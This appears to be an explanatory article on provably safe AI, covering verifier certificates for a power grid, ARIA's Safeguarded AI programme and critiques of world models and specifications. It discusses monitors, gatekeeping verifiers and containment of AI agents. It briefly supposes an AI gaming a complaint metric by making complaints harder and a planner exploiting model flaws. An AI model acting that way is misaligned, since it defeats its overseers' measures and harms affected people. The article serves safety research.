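When a station fails, the frequency falls until batteries replace the lost power. Energy stored in the spinning parts of the other stations slows the fall, and switching off the gas plant removes some of that energy. A simple world model gives the lowest frequency as

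f_min = f_start − 50·P·τ / (2E),

where P is the lost power in megawatts, τ is the time in seconds before the batteries replace it, and E is the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. In this illustration, the model also assumes that the frequency starts at 49.9 Hz or higher, that no station supplies more than 1,000 MW and that the batteries respond within one second. The proposal then goes through these steps:

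1. The AI submits its plan, which would leave 60,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy.
2. The verifier looks for a permitted case that breaks the rule. It finds one in which the frequency starts at 49.9 Hz, a 1,000 MW station fails and the batteries take a full second. The frequency falls by 0.42 Hz to 49.48 Hz, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns this case.
3. The AI proposes switching off a smaller plant, which would leave 70,000 megawatt-seconds. The lowest possible frequency is now 49.54 Hz.
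4. The verifier writes a certificate containing the formula, the assumed limits and the calculation. It adds a short proof that a smaller loss, a faster response or a higher starting frequency can only raise f_min, so the worst case covers all the others.
5. A small, separate program checks the certificate. Only then does the command reach the plant.
6. A monitor checks whether the grid still fits the model. If the batteries become slower than one second, the certificate no longer applies and a backup controller takes over.

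Dalrymple and colleagues include the backup because many systems cannot simply shut down when a monitor finds a problem. The F-16's safety filter relied on an escape manoeuvre for a similar reason.

The certificate does not cover a storm that disables two 1,000 MW stations at once. The frequency could then fall to 49.19 Hz, even with enough batteries to replace all the lost power. A realistic model would also need to include voltages and overloaded lines, which this formula omits.

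### A certificate for a whole controller

A neural network that controlled the grid continuously would need a proof about its behaviour over many steps. Ammann writes that a conventional proof of this kind may be infeasible, and suggests neural certificates instead. These are learned mathematical functions that imply safety if they have certain properties. Finding such a function may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes much less.

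One type, called a supermartingale certificate, puts an upper bound on the probability of failure. It gives every state a nonnegative value V that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the average value after the next step is never higher than the current value, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of V.

Suppose engineers measure a grid's safety margin m in steps from 0, a blackout, to 10. Each minute, the margin shrinks by one step with probability 0.1. Otherwise it grows by one step, or stays at 10 if it is already there. The certificate is V = 1/9^m, which equals 1 at a blackout. For margins from 1 to 9, its average value a minute later is

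0.1/9^(m−1) + 0.9/9^(m+1) = 0.9/9^m + 0.1/9^m = V.

The average therefore stays the same. At a margin of 10, it rises by about 2.3 in 10 billion per minute, because the margin can't grow any further. These increases add up to at most 3.3 in 10 million over a day. If the margin is 7 at the start of the day, V starts at 2.1 in 10 million, so the probability of a blackout that day is at most 5.4 in 10 million, or about one in two million.

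Over a long enough period, the small increases would make this limit useless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

The guarantee is very sensitive to the world model. If the true probability that the margin shrinks is 0.2, the same method can guarantee only a limit of about one in 1,100 per day. The original certificate would still pass every check of its algebra, because the error is in a number that came from outside the proof.

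### What the UK programme has funded and changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been developing these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and that is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to help AI use them, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials.

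ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, whose main task is to define languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. Innovate UK Business Connect (2025) reports a budget of £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces. One early application, described by the University of Oxford (2025), was a project to provide guarantees for AI that analyses business processes. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

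ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, just before it was due to choose a team for £18 million of funding, and moved the money into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

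ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The original plan was to show a safer way of deploying powerful AI before developers made dangerous models openly available. ARIA concluded that events had made this plan out of date. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds that timely international agreement on using verifiers as gatekeepers had become less likely.

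According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by late 2026. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA was also inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group would attack each verified system to look for weaknesses.

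Software is a sensible place to start because results come quickly and the need is urgent. It is also a less demanding test of the 2024 proposal, since a program's instructions define its behavior exactly and nothing comparable exists for a power grid or a hospital. ARIA still lists energy grid balancing as a possible demonstration, and the first-round projects on physical systems will run to completion.

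### Can a model include enough of the world?

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the approach works much less well outside software, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular person's body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises a similar objection, that scientists still do not know what much of human RNA does.

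Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even with a perfect model of physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. They propose estimating those facts from data and allowing for the uncertainty. For example, a model can include a set of possible behaviours for a person instead of a single prediction, and the verifier must prove safety for each of them. The safe-distance rules for cars similarly assume only a limit on how hard the driver ahead will brake.

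Allowing for more possibilities in the model makes the proof more reliable but rules out more actions. If the model of a power grid allowed for any two stations failing together, the AI might have to keep almost every plant running. If it allowed for any number of failures, no plan could be proved safe.

The paper also argues that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that might go wrong. An AI can also cause an accident without an accurate world model.

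A better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least writes them down for others to challenge. Even so, a small proved risk can give a misleading impression of the total. Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something relevant. Without further information about what happens in that case, the total risk could be as high as

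0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or about 1%. Improving the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would reduce this limit by less than a ten-thousandth of its value. Halving the chance of an omission would halve it.

This calculation treats every omission as a disaster. If only one omission in a hundred led to harm, the total would be about 0.01%, but experts would have to justify that figure too, because the proof cannot establish it. The 1% chance of an omission may also be too low when the AI searches through thousands of plans for one that passes. Such a search can favour plans that pass only because of a flaw in the model, just as a robot's planner can favour actions whose results its world model overestimates.

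Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors that can arise over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each period, and a policy is proved safe within the model for n periods, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

A 0.1% chance of error each day leaves a 99.9% chance of no error over one day but only a 69% chance over a year. Renewing the certificate every day would not improve the yearly figure unless the renewal also detected errors in the model.

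### Narrower tasks

The world-model objection is weaker for tasks that require modelling only a small part of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine only has to reject sequences on a fixed list, the proof mainly concerns the software that checks sequences against the list and the hardware it controls. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a more ambitious system that would limit the risk of harm from any new sequence. That system would need a model of how molecules cause disease, which is the kind of knowledge the critics say is missing.

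Engineering has other narrow tasks with well-tested models. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI in which learned models propose actions, a program checks them against fixed limits, and a validated physics solver or other established algorithm makes the final decision. On 100 aircraft shapes new to the system, this workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that converged on a solution from under 1% to 74%.

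That result shows that AI can be useful without making the final decision. But a simulation can converge on a wrong solution, and the system does not prove its actions safe in the sense of the 2024 paper. The system's most demanding application, controlling a small nuclear reactor, depends partly on research that the company has not finished.

### Putting harm into a formula

The grid's specification covers only frequency. An AI could satisfy it by cutting off a town, because lower demand raises the frequency. Engineers can add a rule against disconnecting customers, but that rule needs an exception for emergencies, and the exception needs rules about hospitals.

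Broader tasks are much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm reasonably well until an AI starts optimising for it, because the AI might then reduce complaints by making it harder to complain.

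Learning the specification from human choices doesn't fully solve this. Different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data, and the learned specification is usually another network that people cannot read.

The paper suggests using conservative rules that are sufficient for safety, even if they forbid many harmless actions. Designers can sometimes specify the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify each part. Nobody can write a formula for correctly recognising every pedestrian in an image, but "the car must not hit a pedestrian" is easier to express in terms of positions. AI could also help by finding situations where two proposed rules give different answers, so that people can choose between the rules.

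These methods work best when people already agree on what they want to prevent. For a general assistant, much of the disagreement is about values, which a verifier can't settle. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation, and ARIA has funded social scientists to study how that might work.

### Cheaper proofs and readable code

Another objection in 2024 was that proofs take too much work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, had taken about 20 person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software required a lot of specialist work, but expected AI to take over much of it. Ammann writes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter, but that verification has scaled poorly to larger systems.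 The eight cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can change this for production software and hardware. Better AI is more likely to weaken this objection than the others, because a small program can check a proof however it was found.

Even a successful proof may cover only a narrow property. For example, it might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, without showing that the program does everything its users want.

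Making proofs easier to produce also does not make a world model more accurate. An AI could prove thousands of statements about the grid formula without discovering that the batteries had become slower. Even proofs about software depend on a model of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite attacks that got around such proofs by exploiting the hardware's physical behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats the match between the verified model and the actual system as a central test of such evidence.

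The FAR.AI talk supports AI-written proofs of software but argues that they cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself. Verified software could still limit the damage an unsafe AI can do, for example by making it harder for the AI to break out of a restricted computer system. This would be useful even if nobody ever wrote an adequate specification of harm.

The alternative is to turn what the network has learned into readable code and prove the code correct. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a small example in which an automated method took a network and extracted a program for adding numbers. A verifier then proved that the program worked for all numbers, including those outside the training data. The proof covers the extracted program, so it is safest to run that program instead of the network.

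The speaker calls this a toy example, and a large model would be far harder to turn into readable code. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this route as a possible alternative to their own. They consider research into the insides of networks useful, but they do not think it gives assurances as strong as formal verification does.
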